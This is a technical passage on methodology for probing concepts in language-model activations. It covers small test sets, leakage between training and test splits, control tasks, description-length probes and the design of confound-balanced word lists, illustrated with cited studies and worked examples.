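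The bell-curve model, which also allows for competition between options, explains more. With the filtered counts, it predicts an average of about 86% for locations and 93% for organisations. On that estimate, the shape of the hierarchies accounts for 7 or 8 of the 25 points. The estimate is rough because some wrong options are harder to rule out than others. Sakata and colleagues give the example of Leping, a city in China, which the method assigned to India. Another Asian country is harder to rule out than a European one.

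The real number of options is also uncertain, because the paper does not state how many candidate parents the test included for any domain. To test whether the maps work on unfamiliar parts of a hierarchy, the researchers trained on places in Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on places in Asia and Africa. If the options included only Asian and African countries, there were about a hundred at most. With fewer options at the country step, less of the gap could be attributed to the hierarchy's shape.

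The paper presents the scores for each step only as a chart, after correcting for chance. An earlier version in Japanese, *言語モデルに線形に内在する階層的概念* (坂田, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026), reports that in Llama 3 8B accuracy was high at the upper steps, even for maps fitted at another step. This suggests that the lowest step lowers the average for locations. But if the upper two location steps were as accurate as the organisation steps, at 0.93, accuracy at the country step would have to be 0.18 for the average to be 0.68. If it were 0.60, the upper steps would average 0.72, well below the figure for organisations, even though the numbers of options are similar.

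Other results in the paper also suggest that the shape of the hierarchy only partly explains the scores. Research topics have slightly fewer options than locations at every step, yet they score 16 points lower. The gap between organisations and locations varies by model, from 11 points in Qwen3 14B to 25 in Llama 3.1 8B, although the filtered hierarchies are nearly the same size.

A simpler method uses the average vector of a parent's members as the parent's direction. With this method, the ranking reversed for Llama 3.1 8B, with an accuracy of 0.41 for locations and 0.35 for organisations. Organisations still scored higher in the other three models.

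A second test in the paper compares only two parents, so the size of the hierarchy has no direct effect. The researchers subtracted the direction for an item's true parent from the model's activations, added the direction for another parent, and checked which parent the model then gave the higher probability. This succeeded for 67% of locations and 57% of organisations in Llama 3.1 8B. However, the test measures influence on the model's output, and organisations did better than locations in the other three models.

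The two lists were also compiled differently. The 196 organisations are names that GPT-5 proposed and the researchers then found in Wikidata, so most are likely to be famous. The places come from a geographical dataset with about 25,000 entries even after filtering, so they are bound to include obscure ones. The gap may therefore partly reflect how often each name appeared in the model's training data.

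### Uncertainty in small test sets

The averages in that comparison give every step equal weight, however few items it has. The upper organisation step has only 18 items in total, yet it makes up half of the domain's score. If 6 of the 18 were in the test set, one more error would lower the step's accuracy by 17 points and the domain's average by 8.

The same problem affects a language probe. With a fifth of the invented list set aside for testing, there are 8 test languages and 80 test cities. If the probes identify 7 and 70 of them, recall is 87.5% for both classes, but the estimate for languages is much less certain. A *Wilson interval* gives a plausible range for the true recall. For a recall of p on n independent words, it runs between:

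(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With z = 1.96, the 95% interval is about 53% to 98% for the languages and 79% to 93% for the cities. Even if the probe got all 8 languages right, its true recall could still be 68%, so the result would not show that it does better on languages than on cities.

The language probe's overall accuracy can look much more precise than its recall, because most of the 200 test rows are negatives. Those rows give a good estimate of the false-positive rate but no information about recall. Balanced accuracy removes the effect of the base rate, but half of it is recall, which still depends on the 8 languages.

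A small class can be put to better use by training five probes, each leaving out a different fifth of the words, and testing each probe on the words it left out, so that every language is tested once. If the probes identify 35 of the 40 languages, the interval narrows to roughly 74% to 95%. The interval is approximate because the five probes share most of their training data.

Adding sentences helps much less. If each of the 8 test languages appears in 10 sentences, there are 80 rows, and an interval that treats them as independent would be as narrow as the one for cities. But a probe that misclassifies *Swahili* in one sentence will probably do so in others. A common approximation for n rows with k sentences per word is:

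effective number of rows = n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between results for the same word. If ρ is 0.8, the 80 rows give about as much information as 10 independent ones. The extra sentences show how consistently the probe handles those 8 languages in different contexts, but little about its performance on other languages.

### Experiments with rare classes and few examples

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) varied the base rate and the amount of training data on 113 yes/no tasks. Some were similar to concept probing, such as identifying whether a place is in Italy or whether an athlete plays basketball. Others involved whole texts, such as detecting spam. Every test set had at least 100 examples, and the average was 1,945.

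The researchers wanted to know whether sparse autoencoders could help when data are difficult. A *sparse autoencoder* converts an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, in the hope that each number corresponds to a recognisable concept. The idea is reasonable for a class with 40 words, because if one number already corresponds to "language", a probe might need only a few examples to find it.

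In one experiment, the share of positive examples ranged from 5% to 95% and was the same in the training and test sets. In another, the number of training examples ranged from 2 to 1,024. The researchers sensibly measured performance by AUROC, since accuracy would have changed with the share of positives even if the probe had stayed the same.

For each task, they trained five kinds of ordinary probe, including logistic regression, and selected the one with the highest AUROC on validation data. They then added probes on sparse-autoencoder features to the candidates, selected again, and compared the two winners on the test set. Adding these probes did not improve results on average at any base rate or training size. The main experiments used Gemma-2-9B, and the results were similar in Llama-3.1-8B.

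This is good evidence that sparse autoencoders do not generally solve the problem of small or rare classes. The main results are comparisons between sets of methods under the same conditions, so they do not show how much a low base rate or a short word list harms an ordinary probe.

In the experiment with few training examples, most methods had a perfect validation AUROC at the smallest training sizes, so Kantamneni and colleagues could not use it to choose between those methods. They broke ties in favour of the sparse-autoencoder probes, which is why their procedure selected those probes so often when data were scarce. With 4 to 12 training examples, they held out two examples at a time for validation. If only one of the two belongs to the class, there is only one pair to rank, so the AUROC is either 0 or 1 unless the scores tie.

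## Small classes, repeated words and memorisation

A probe on Llama-3-8B has 4,096 weights, enough to fit almost any labelling of 800 training words. This can raise the test score, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on how the researcher divides the rows between training and test.

### Why a linear probe can fit any labels

Let y be 1 for members of the class and −1 for all other words. A probe fits N training words perfectly if its weights satisfy

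w · hᵢ = yᵢ for i = 1, …, N

This is a system of N linear equations with 4,096 unknowns. If the vectors are *linearly independent*, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, the system has a solution for every set of labels. Up to 4,096 vectors can be independent in 4,096 dimensions, and 800 words is well below that limit.

Thomas Cover published a more general result in 1965, which also applies when there are more words than dimensions. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks*, give it in this form. For N vectors in *general position* in d dimensions, the number of labellings that a linear classifier without a constant can reproduce is

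C(N, d) = 2 × Σ (N − 1 choose k), summed over k from 0 to d − 1

General position means that any d of the vectors are linearly independent, or all of them if there are fewer than d. A constant such as b counts as one extra dimension.

The four corners of a square are a simple example. They lie in two dimensions and the constant adds a third, so C(4, 3) = 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. There are 16 ways to label four points yes or no, and a straight line can reproduce 14 of them. The other two are those in which opposite corners match and neighbouring corners differ.

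When N is no larger than d, the formula gives 2^N, the total number of possible labellings. A linear probe can therefore separate 1,000 vectors in general position in 4,096 dimensions under all 2^1000 labellings. Almost none of these labellings correspond to a concept, so 100% training accuracy is no evidence that the vectors encode one.

The share of labellings that a probe can reproduce falls to one half when N = 2d, where N is the number of words and d is the number of weights, including the constant. With 4,096 weights and a constant, that happens at 8,194 words. With static vectors of 300 numbers, it happens at 602 words, and a probe has about a one in a trillion chance of fitting random labels for 800 words. A perfect training score on 800 words would therefore show that the labels are related to the vectors in some way.

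Real vectors may not be in general position. In *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026), the same two researchers note that this assumption usually fails when data lie on a low-dimensional structure. The number of labellings a probe can fit then depends on the *rank* of the vectors and can't exceed C(N, rank). The rank is the largest number of vectors in the set that are linearly independent. If 800 word vectors had a rank of only 200, a probe could fit almost no random labelling of them, even though each vector contains 4,096 numbers.

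The rank of the training vectors is easy to compute, but a high rank does not guarantee that training will find a perfect fit. The vectors may differ only slightly in most directions, and fitting arbitrary labels would then require very large weights, which the penalty in the probe's loss discourages.

Cover's result also helps explain why researchers need held-out words. Suppose someone adds a test word to the 800 training words and all 801 vectors are independent. Some weights that fit the training labels then classify the new word as an example of the concept and others don't, so the training labels alone don't determine the answer. If the probe still classifies most new words correctly, their vectors must share something with those of the training words, but this could be a spelling pattern or a shared second meaning instead of the concept.

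### Repeated words and random splits

When rows are split at random, the same word can appear in both the training and test sets. Suppose a researcher collects 20 sentences for each of the 40 languages on the invented list and puts a random 80% of all rows in the training set. On average, 16 of the 20 *Swahili* sentences go into the training set and 4 into the test set. The chance that a given language has no training sentence is 0.2^20, or about one in a hundred trillion, so the training set almost certainly includes every language in the test set.

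Using fewer sentences per word reduces the overlap between training and test words surprisingly little. With five sentences per word, the word in a test row also appears in training 99.8% of the time, and with two sentences it still does about 80% of the time.

At layer 0 of a model such as Llama, a word has the same vector in every sentence, so a test row for *Swahili* is an exact copy of a training row. In later layers the vectors differ, but they usually still have a component that identifies the word. A linear probe can add up these components for the 40 languages and work like a lookup table. Such a probe labels *Swahili* as a language in any sentence, but its output for *Tagalog* is not useful if *Tagalog* was not on the list.

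The effect can be large even when the probe has learned something about languages in general. Suppose it would recognise 60% of languages without seeing them in training, and has memorised 90% of the other 40%. Its recall under a random split would be 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9, or 96%.

A *split by word* puts all the sentences for a word in either the training set or the test set. With 32 languages in the training set and 8 in the test set, memorising the training words no longer helps, and the same probe's recall falls to about 60%. This estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only 8 words.

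The researcher also has to decide what counts as the same word. A program that compares strings will treat *Danish* and *danish*, or *Beijing* and *Beijing's*, as different words and may put them on different sides of the train/test split. It is safer to group such variants before splitting.

Levy and colleagues named this problem *lexical memorisation* in 2015. They studied classifiers that took the vectors of two words and predicted whether the second was a more general term for the first, as *animal* is for *dog*. If *animal* was the second word in many positive training pairs, a classifier could accept every pair that ended in *animal* without comparing the two words.

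Keeping the words in the training and test sets separate prevents the classifier from memorising particular words, but Levy and colleagues also found that classifiers often accepted false pairs made by combining words from different correct pairs. The classifiers had apparently learned to recognise typical general terms, which can include words that weren't in the training set, and to ignore the other word in the pair. A concept probe receives only one word, so it can't ignore half of its input, but it can still learn a property that the words in its class happen to share.

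### How a bad split can lower the score

Leakage between training and test data usually makes a probe look better than it is, but it makes the probe look worse when similar rows have opposite labels.

In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, a case study by a single independent researcher, Yen (2026) trained logistic-regression probes on activations from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to distinguish two versions of each example in NQ-Swap, a dataset of questions with supporting passages. One version keeps the original passage, and the other replaces the answer in the passage with a different name or other item, so that the passage contradicts what a model may have learned.

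When Yen split the rows at random, one version of an example could be in the training set and the other in the test set. The two versions have nearly identical text but different labels, so a probe that has learned the label of one tends to give the other the same, wrong label. Held-out accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244 with this split. When Yen kept both versions in the same set, accuracy at layer 8 was 0.56, and the best layer reached about 0.88.

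Chance accuracy on two equally common labels is 0.5, so 0.244 is much further from chance than 0.56 and shows that the probe was using some information. The probe recognised which example each row came from, and because of the split, that information led it to wrong answers. Reversing its answers would raise accuracy to 0.756, but that score would also be an artefact of the split.

The bad split also affected the choice of layer. Two selection rules Yen used with it chose layer 20, where the probe did poorly on the task of interest. A correct split doesn't entirely solve this, because held-out accuracy was still higher at layer 20 (0.88) than at layer 28 (0.82), where the probe did best on that task.

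A subtler version of the problem came up in an online forum discussion about probes for the truth of statements. One participant had trained probes on a copy of LLaMA-2-13B with shuffled weights, using 1,500 statements about cities and 1,500 negated ones. Some probes scored below 50%, and other participants asked how a reasonable classifier could do worse than chance on two equally common labels.

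They attributed this to the dataset being balanced within each topic. Suppose it has ten statements about India, five true and five false. If more true than false ones land in the training set, the test set is left with more false than true ones. A probe that learns to associate *India* with true statements will then tend to be wrong on the test statements about India.

If ten statements, five true and five false, are split at random into eight for training and two for testing, a probe that only repeats the more common training label has an average accuracy of about 28%. In 56% of splits, the test set has one true and one false statement, so giving both the same answer gets one right. In the other 44%, both test statements have the label that was less common in training, so the probe gets both wrong.

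This mostly matters when the vectors contain little usable information about the label, as in a network with shuffled weights. A strong signal for truth would outweigh a slight association with *India*. The participant also tried 10,000 new inputs with randomly chosen labels, and the very low scores disappeared. Another suggestion was to draw the training and test sets with replacement, which removes the negative association but allows the same statement to appear in both. Putting all the statements about India in the same set avoids both problems and also tests whether the probe works on unfamiliar topics.

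Word lists have the same problem when a name appears in two classes. In the 1,000-row dataset from the section on shared names, 30 strings, such as *Austin*, appear once as a city and once as a first name. Suppose a probe classifies every other word correctly but gives these strings the label it saw in training. With a random 80/20 split, about 10 of the pairs have one row on each side, and each causes an error in the test set. About one more pair falls entirely in the test set and causes one error. With about 11 errors in 200 test rows, accuracy is roughly 94.6%. With a split by word, about 6 pairs fall in the test set and cause one error each, so accuracy is 97%.

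Equal class sizes can also cause problems when a researcher holds out one word at a time for testing. If a list has 20 languages and 20 other words, holding out a language leaves 19 languages and 20 other words for training. A probe that has learned only which label is more common will have an accuracy of zero, because the held-out word always belongs to the smaller class.

### Control tasks

Researchers often want to know how much of a score could come from memorisation. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this with labels that the model cannot have learned. They started from *part-of-speech tagging*, which means labelling each word in a sentence as a noun, verb or other type, with 45 tags in all. The procedure has four steps:

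1. List every distinct word in the data.
2. Draw a random tag for each word, with the same probabilities as in the real data.
3. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence. If *run* gets the tag for adjectives, it is an adjective everywhere.
4. Train the same kind of probe on the same vectors with these random tags, and test it on the same held-out sentences.

The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe can get them right only by identifying each word and remembering its tag. The difference between the two scores is the probe's *selectivity*:

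selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang used nearly 40,000 training sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text with hand-labelled grammar. The vectors came from the first layer of ELMo, an early language model that computes a word's vector from the whole sentence. They compared linear probes with small neural networks:

| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
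|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes predict part of speech about equally well, but the large network is much better at memorising. Its score of 97.3 is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2. Even the linear probe learned the random tags well enough to predict them correctly for 71.2% of held-out occurrences.

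The researchers tried several ways to limit memorisation. Smaller hidden layers worked well. Training on fewer sentences did too, probably because learning a general rule takes fewer examples than memorising thousands of separate words. A penalty on large weights also helped at the right strength. *Dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of the input or network during training, did not reliably help with the neural networks.

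The large network also often labelled *Systems* in the company name *Environmental Systems Co.* as a plural proper noun, when the correct tag is singular. The linear probe made this error much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the network combined two cues, the plural *-s* and the word's being part of a name. If so, the network built the distinction itself, without the model having represented it.

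Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe scored 97.2 on ELMo's first layer and 96.6 on its second, but selectivity was 26.0 on the first and 31.4 on the second. Accuracy on the random tags fell by six points between the layers, which suggests that words are harder to identify in the second. The probe may therefore score slightly higher on part of speech in the first layer because it uses word identity. However, higher selectivity doesn't show that the second layer represents part of speech better, since the increase comes entirely from lower accuracy on the random tags.

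### Applying a control task to a word list

A control for the language probe could label 40 randomly chosen words as the class and the other 960 as everything else. This keeps the base rate the same as in the real task.

Plain accuracy is a poor measure here, because a probe can score 96% on the control by always predicting "no". The language probe from the previous section has an accuracy of 94.8%, so its selectivity would be −1.2 points. With balanced accuracy, it would score 92.5% on the language task and 50% on the control, for a selectivity of 42.5 points.

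Part-of-speech labels also depend more on context than concept labels do. *Run* is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, so memorising one tag per word isn't enough for part-of-speech tagging. *Swahili* usually has the same label in every sentence of a concept-probing dataset. If the researcher splits the rows of such a dataset at random, a probe that perfectly memorises each word's label will score 100% on both the real task and the control, so its selectivity will be zero.

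If the list has one row per word and no sentences, a control task amounts to shuffling the labels. Yen used shuffled labels in 2026 as part of a broader set of checks, which the paper compares to control tasks. Yen was testing whether a probe trained on NQ-Swap could also detect when a model replaced a year in the text with one it had memorised while splitting a biography into separate claims. At the last layer, the probe had an AUROC of 0.98 at distinguishing 108 such claims from 62 that copied the year in the text.

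For comparison, Yen scored the same claims with each of 1,000 random directions in activation space. At that layer, the middle 95% of their AUROCs ranged from 0.09 to 0.91. Random directions should average about 0.5, but a single one can score very high or very low on a small set of similar texts. Comparing a probe only with the average would therefore make many ordinary results look impressive.

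The probe's 0.98 was outside this range. After a correction for testing 21 layers, the probe did significantly better than random directions only at the last layer. Even there, the difference was no longer significant when Yen drew the random directions to match the variation in the claims' activations.

Yen trained only 100 shuffled-label probes per layer for the corrected test, which is too few for a significant result. Even if none of them matches the real probe, the p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01, and correcting for 21 layers raises it to about 0.21. Getting below 0.05 would require at least 420 shuffled probes per layer.

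A single control run with shuffled labels is not much use for a concept probe. With two equally common labels and 200 test words, accuracy on random labels has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, so one run could easily score 54% by chance. It is better to repeat the control with many random labellings and report the spread.

### What control tasks miss

Hewitt and Liang also explain how high the control score can go. A probe can predict the random label of a word only if it saw that word in training, and for any other word it has to guess. If s is the share of test rows whose words appear in training, and c is the accuracy of guessing, then the highest score to expect is

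s + (1 − s) × c

With two equally common labels, a probe that memorises its training words reaches a control accuracy of 100% when every test word also appears in training, 75% when half of them do, and 50% when none do. If the data is split by word, no test word appears in training, so control accuracy falls to chance whether the probe is a small linear classifier or a huge network. Selectivity is then just accuracy minus chance, and adds almost nothing to the held-out score.

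A control task is therefore most useful for studies that split rows at random, including older studies being reinterpreted. When the data is split by word, it mainly helps catch mistakes. If the average control score over many random labellings is clearly above chance, some words are probably in both the training and test sets. This check can miss variants such as *Danish* and *danish* if they receive separate random labels, because memorising one label then doesn't help predict the other.

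Control tasks also fail to detect cues that several words share. Suppose a language probe relies entirely on the endings *-ish*, *-ese* and *-ian* and reaches a balanced accuracy of 76.8% on the invented list. In the control task, words with these endings get random labels, so the endings don't help the probe classify new words and its balanced accuracy is about 50%. Selectivity is 27 points, even though the probe has learned only a spelling rule.

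The same is true of any other property that is more common in the class than outside it, such as being a nationality adjective or having several meanings. Random labels break the link between the property and the label, so the control score doesn't reflect how useful the property was in the real task. A text-only baseline is a better test for spelling cues because it can use the same endings as the probe.

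### Description length

The difficulty of learning a set of labels can be informative even when the final accuracy is not. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this difficulty as the length of a message. A sender who has the vectors and their labels must transmit the labels, in as few bits as possible, to a receiver who has only the vectors.

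A probe can shorten the message. If it gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 0.07 bits when p is 0.95, 1 bit when p is 0.5, and 4.3 bits when p is 0.05. But the receiver also needs the probe, so even if a large probe has memorised every label, the message must include the bits that describe the probe. The total number of bits for the labels and the probe is called the *description length*.

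Voita and Titov estimate it in two ways. A *variational code* charges for the probe directly. It treats each weight as uncertain and charges more the further the weights have to move from a distribution that the sender and receiver agreed on in advance:

length = KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ)]

Here α is the distribution agreed in advance, β is the distribution of the weights after training, KL measures how much β differs from α, and E is the average over weights drawn from β. A weight that needs little precision takes few bits to send.

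An *online code* never transmits the probe. The sender transmits a small first block of labels without any compression, and both sides train the same probe on it. They use that probe to encode the second block, retrain on both blocks, and continue until they reach the end of the data:

length = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block | probe trained on all earlier blocks)

The first block has t₁ labels, each with K possible values. If a probe learns quickly, the later blocks take fewer bits to encode, so this code is shorter when patterns show up after a few examples. It is also easier to use, since it only requires training an ordinary probe repeatedly.

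The researchers tested both codes on ELMo with Hewitt and Liang's data and random tags, using a network with two hidden layers. The table gives test accuracy and the length of the variational code in kilobits. Sending the tags as if all 45 were equally likely would take about 5,100 kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, part of speech | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, part of speech | Code length, random tags |
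|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, with a selectivity of −2.6 points. That layer has no information from the rest of the sentence. The probe needs this information to tag a word like *run*, but not to predict a random tag, which depends only on the word. Code lengths show that part of speech is easier to read from the vectors than random tags, although selectivity seems to suggest the opposite. The online code is also shorter for the real tags, at 173 kilobits compared with 302 for the random ones.

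The variational method also removes units that the probe doesn't need. At layer 0, the probe's two hidden layers started with 1,000 units each. The probe for part of speech kept 33 units in the first hidden layer and 49 in the second, while the probe for random tags kept 214 and 137.

Accuracy also depended more than code length did on how the researchers built the probe. They tried ten combinations of probe size and depth at layer 0. The random tags had higher accuracy than the real tags in eight of them, but a longer code in all ten. Layer 1 was slightly more accurate than layer 2 with one random seed and less accurate with another, but its code was always clearly shorter.

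Researchers still use probes based on description length. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) both describe such probes.

Measuring how well a probe compresses labels requires some care with a short word list. Encoding 800 yes/no labels takes 800 bits without compression, but only about 194 bits if the code uses the fact that 4% of the words are languages. A probe that has learned only this base rate would appear to compress the labels by a factor of four. It is fairer to compare the probe's code length with the 194 bits, especially when classes differ in size.

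The length of an online code also depends on the order of the words. Voita and Titov had about 950,000 training occurrences, so their first block of 0.1% contained hundreds of labels. In a list of 800 words, the first 0.1% is less than one word, and even the first 25 words would contain only one language on average. A list this small needs larger blocks, and the researcher should average the code's length over several random orders.

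If the list has many sentences per word, all the sentences for a word should go in the same block. Otherwise the probe can memorise *Swahili* from an early block and encode its later occurrences in fewer bits. A random split gives the probe a similar advantage.

Grouping the sentences does not stop the probe from using a spelling cue. A probe can learn a simple ending such as *-ish* from only a few examples, so a language probe that relies on endings may have a shorter description length than one that learns a genuine but more complicated pattern in the languages' vectors.

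## Designing a word list that separates the concept from its confounds

A carefully built word list can rule out some of these confounds before anyone trains a probe. This section's example turns the invented 1,000-row list into a test of the class "city". As before, the scores are only illustrative.

### Deciding what the label means

The label "city" can mean that a word is able to name a city, or that it names one in a particular sentence. Under the first definition, *Austin* is a positive example wherever it appears. Under the second, it is positive in "Austin approved its budget" and negative in "Austin forgot his keys". If the dataset uses the first definition, a probe that correctly identifies what *Austin* means in each sentence will be marked wrong on the second one.

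The first definition suits words presented without context. It needs a cut-off, because almost any name is shared by some small place, such as the town of Kevin, Montana. A researcher might count only cities with at least 100,000 people and only first names with at least 1,000 recorded births. The researcher should fix both cut-offs before training, because they may otherwise be tempted to relabel the words that a probe gets wrong.

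### Four equal cells

The next step is to cross the concept with the confound, which here is whether a word is also a person's name. The list has 60 cities that share their name with people, so each of the four cells gets 60 words. Cities then make up half of the people's names and half of the other words, so whether a word is a person's name no longer helps predict its label.

Suppose two probes classify these 240 words, each tested only on words that were not in its training data:

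| Cell | Example | Probe A, correct | Probe B, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| City and person's name | *Austin* | 18 of 60 (30%) | 48 of 60 (80%) |
| City only | *Warsaw* | 57 of 60 (95%) | 48 of 60 (80%) |
| Person's name only | *Kevin* | 57 of 60 (95%) | 48 of 60 (80%) |
| Neither | *basket* | 60 of 60 (100%) | 48 of 60 (80%) |
| All words | | 192 of 240 (80%) | 192 of 240 (80%) |

The averages are identical, but probe A fails on most cities that are also people's names. This failure would be even harder to see with the original list, whose 400 cities, 200 first names and 200 common nouns include only 60 words like *Austin*. With the same accuracy in each cell, probe A would score 91.4% on those 800 rows because the cell it fails on is so small, while probe B would still score 80%.

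With 60 words, the 95% interval for probe A's score of 30% runs from about 20% to 43%, so chance can't explain the failure. The probe may fail because it treats a person's name as evidence against a city, or because the vectors mostly represent people. The first cause is more likely if the probe also misses names that usually refer to the city in text.

Having equal numbers of examples for each combination of labels also matters in the training data. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a grammar to generate sentences labeled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain, such as news or science. They made two of the labels increasingly correlated in the training data, then tested probes on sentences without that correlation. The probes' scores tracked the true labels equally well up to a correlation of 0.5, but less well beyond it.

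On the full invented list, the correlation between being a city and being a person's name is −0.27. If the negative set contains only first names, it is −0.81. The comparison suggests that the choice of negatives matters more here than the 60 shared names. The grammar's short, regular sentences are easier to classify than real text, so 0.5 is not a safe limit in general. Mueller and colleagues also point out that, without further assumptions, no method can separate two concepts that always occur together. Words like *Austin* and *basket* break the association, so removing them discards the most informative examples.

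The four cells don't control for every confound. A rule that accepts every proper name is right about *Austin*, *Warsaw* and *basket*, and scores 75%. Filling the last cell with names such as *Samsung* and *Danube* instead of common nouns lowers its score to 50%. Several kinds of name are better than one. If the cell held only companies, a probe for places in general would score 100%, because it would accept *Austin* and *Warsaw* and reject *Kevin* and *Samsung*. Adding rivers and countries would lower its score, because it would wrongly accept them.

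### The same word with both labels

A stronger design uses only the 60 shared names and gives each one both labels, in different sentences. If every name appears in ten sentences about the city and ten about a person, a classifier that uses only the name assigns all 20 the same label and gets exactly half right. Word identity, spelling, frequency and token count then can't predict the label, because they are the same for both labels.

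"Austin approved its budget" and "Austin forgot his keys" both begin with the name, so a left-to-right model gives *Austin* the same vector in both, and no probe on that vector can beat 50% at telling the city from the person. Moving the name to the end solves this because the model has then already read the words that distinguish the two, as in "The council approved a budget for Austin" and "The boy who forgot his keys was Austin".

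The researcher still needs to split the data by word. Each name appears in equal numbers of positive and negative sentences, so a random split can make a weak probe score below chance, as it did with the true and false statements about India.

Too few languages share their names with people for this design. Only 2 of the 40 on the invented list do, so a single error would change accuracy in that cell by 50 percentage points. Adding obscure languages would help little, because few of their names are surnames and the model may have rarely encountered them.

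A more practical design for languages crosses language names with nationality adjectives. *Danish* is both, *Esperanto* is only a language, *Brazilian* is only an adjective, and *basket* is neither. The same word can also be labeled differently by context, with *Danish* as a language in "She learned Danish" and an adjective in "She bought a Danish chair". This design tests the second meaning that most language names have, but it doesn't test people's names.

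### When the sentence gives the label away

Once the ambiguous word no longer predicts the label, the rest of the sentence has to. If every sentence about the city mentions a budget and every sentence about the person mentions keys, a probe can score 100% by detecting *budget*. Making the sentences more alike only moves the cue to another word. "Austin balanced its budget" and "Austin balanced his budget" differ only in the pronoun, so a probe can predict the label by detecting *its* or *his*.

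A sentence with no cue, such as "They talked about Austin", would leave the name ambiguous. The confound therefore can't be removed completely, but a researcher can measure it, for example by replacing the name with an invented one, as in "The council approved a budget for Zorvik". If the probe scores *Zorvik* as highly as *Austin*, the context is enough to explain the scores. This isn't necessarily a fault, since a human reader would also conclude that Zorvik is a place. But the result is then evidence about how the model uses context, not about what it has learned about Austin.

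Researchers can hold out sentence templates as well as words, but this leaves many sentences unused. For example, 60 names and 10 templates make 600 sentences. Training on 48 names in 8 templates uses 384 of them, and testing on the other 12 names in the other 2 templates uses 24. The remaining 192 combine a training name with a test template or the reverse, so they belong in neither set. Two test templates are also far too few to show that a probe works on new sentences, so a real study would need dozens.

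In May 2026, Abdelwahab and colleagues published a procedure that stops the template from predicting the label. They used 30,000 passages of one to three sentences from old books as templates. For each template, GPT-4o wrote one example with the concept and one without it, both imitating the template's structure. GPT-4o then labeled every example again in response to a second prompt, and the researchers kept only pairs whose two labels differed.

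They revised the labelling prompt until it was more than 90% accurate on at least 360 human-labelled examples. If 10% of labels were wrong and the errors were independent, about 1% of the correctly written pairs that passed the filter would have swapped labels. A pair in which neither example contained the concept would pass 18% of the time, with one wrong label. The filter therefore catches labelling errors better than writing errors.

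The wording can still reveal the label. For the concept of ambition, probes on the average of the layer-0 vectors in Llama-3-8B, which contain no information about context, reached 87% accuracy. Probes on the last token's vector reached 91% at layer 15 and 92% at the final layer. Words such as *aim* are arguably part of what ambition means, so the 87% is not entirely due to a confound, but it leaves little room for improvement at later layers. The researchers also checked only a few examples against their templates.

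### Tests on new words and new wording

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, sets out three controls for cues like these. Applied to cities, they would work as follows:

- **Leave one word out.** Remove every sentence containing *Austin* from the training data, and test the probe on those sentences.
- **Paraphrase.** Test the probe on "Austin's spending plan passed" after training it on "Austin approved its budget".
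- **Word swap.** Break the link between a suspected cue and the label, for example by adding *budget* to sentences about people.

The June 2026 paper describes these controls but reports no results from them. Reblitz-Richardson tested whether a probe for moral and immoral actions transferred between types of sentence, using 200 sentence pairs of four types. In one type, the motive changes, as when someone lies to *protect* or to *humiliate* a brother. In another, the recipient changes, as when a man gives his last bread to a *hungry* or a *wealthy* stranger.

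Probes trained on three types and tested on the fourth averaged 84.8% accuracy on the finished OLMo-2 1B model, close to their 85.8% on types seen in training. A bag-of-words classifier had 59.8% accuracy. The paper argues that these results make the leave-one-word-out and word-swap controls unnecessary, and it leaves paraphrasing for future work.

That conclusion is too strong, because a bag-of-words baseline has no information about words missing from its training data and was bound to do badly on a new type. Static word vectors would be a harder baseline, because *humiliate* and *hurt* have similar associations. Many of the printed pairs also contrast a pleasant word with an unpleasant one, such as *safe* with *hurt* or *innocent* with *guilty*. A probe for pleasantness might therefore transfer quite well, though it would fail on *hungry* and *wealthy*. Putting unpleasant words into moral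 sentences would directly test how much the original probe relies on pleasantness.

### What filtering removes

Deleting ambiguous words, which many researchers prefer to designing around them, can shrink some classes more than others. On the invented list, it would remove the names shared with people and the names with a more common everyday meaning. If these two groups don't overlap, 320 of the 400 cities, 38 of the 40 languages and 80 of the 160 organisations would remain. The organisations' share of the list would fall from 16% to 9.5%. If 28 of the remaining languages are also nationality adjectives, deleting those too would leave only 10 languages.

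Removing ambiguous words leaves names that are not typical of their class. The list loses some of the best-known organisations, such as *Apple*, *Shell*, *Ford* and *Disney*, and cities such as *Florence* and *Charlotte*. This can lower the score, because the remaining names are rarer, or raise it, because they have only one meaning. Either way, the result applies to unambiguous names, not to cities or organisations in general. A researcher can partly address this by leaving the ambiguous words out of training but keeping them as a separate test set.

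Filtering a long list by hand is slow, but automatic tools make mistakes about meaning. Latifi (2025), in *Is 'Hope' a Person or an Idea?*, tested six systems on a short passage full of misleading names, including a person called Justice Hope. spaCy, a popular open-source language toolkit, labelled only 4 of the 13 tokens in people's names as a person, though it made no false identifications. A filter based on it would have left most of these names on the list. Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 did much better, each scoring an F1 of 0.96.

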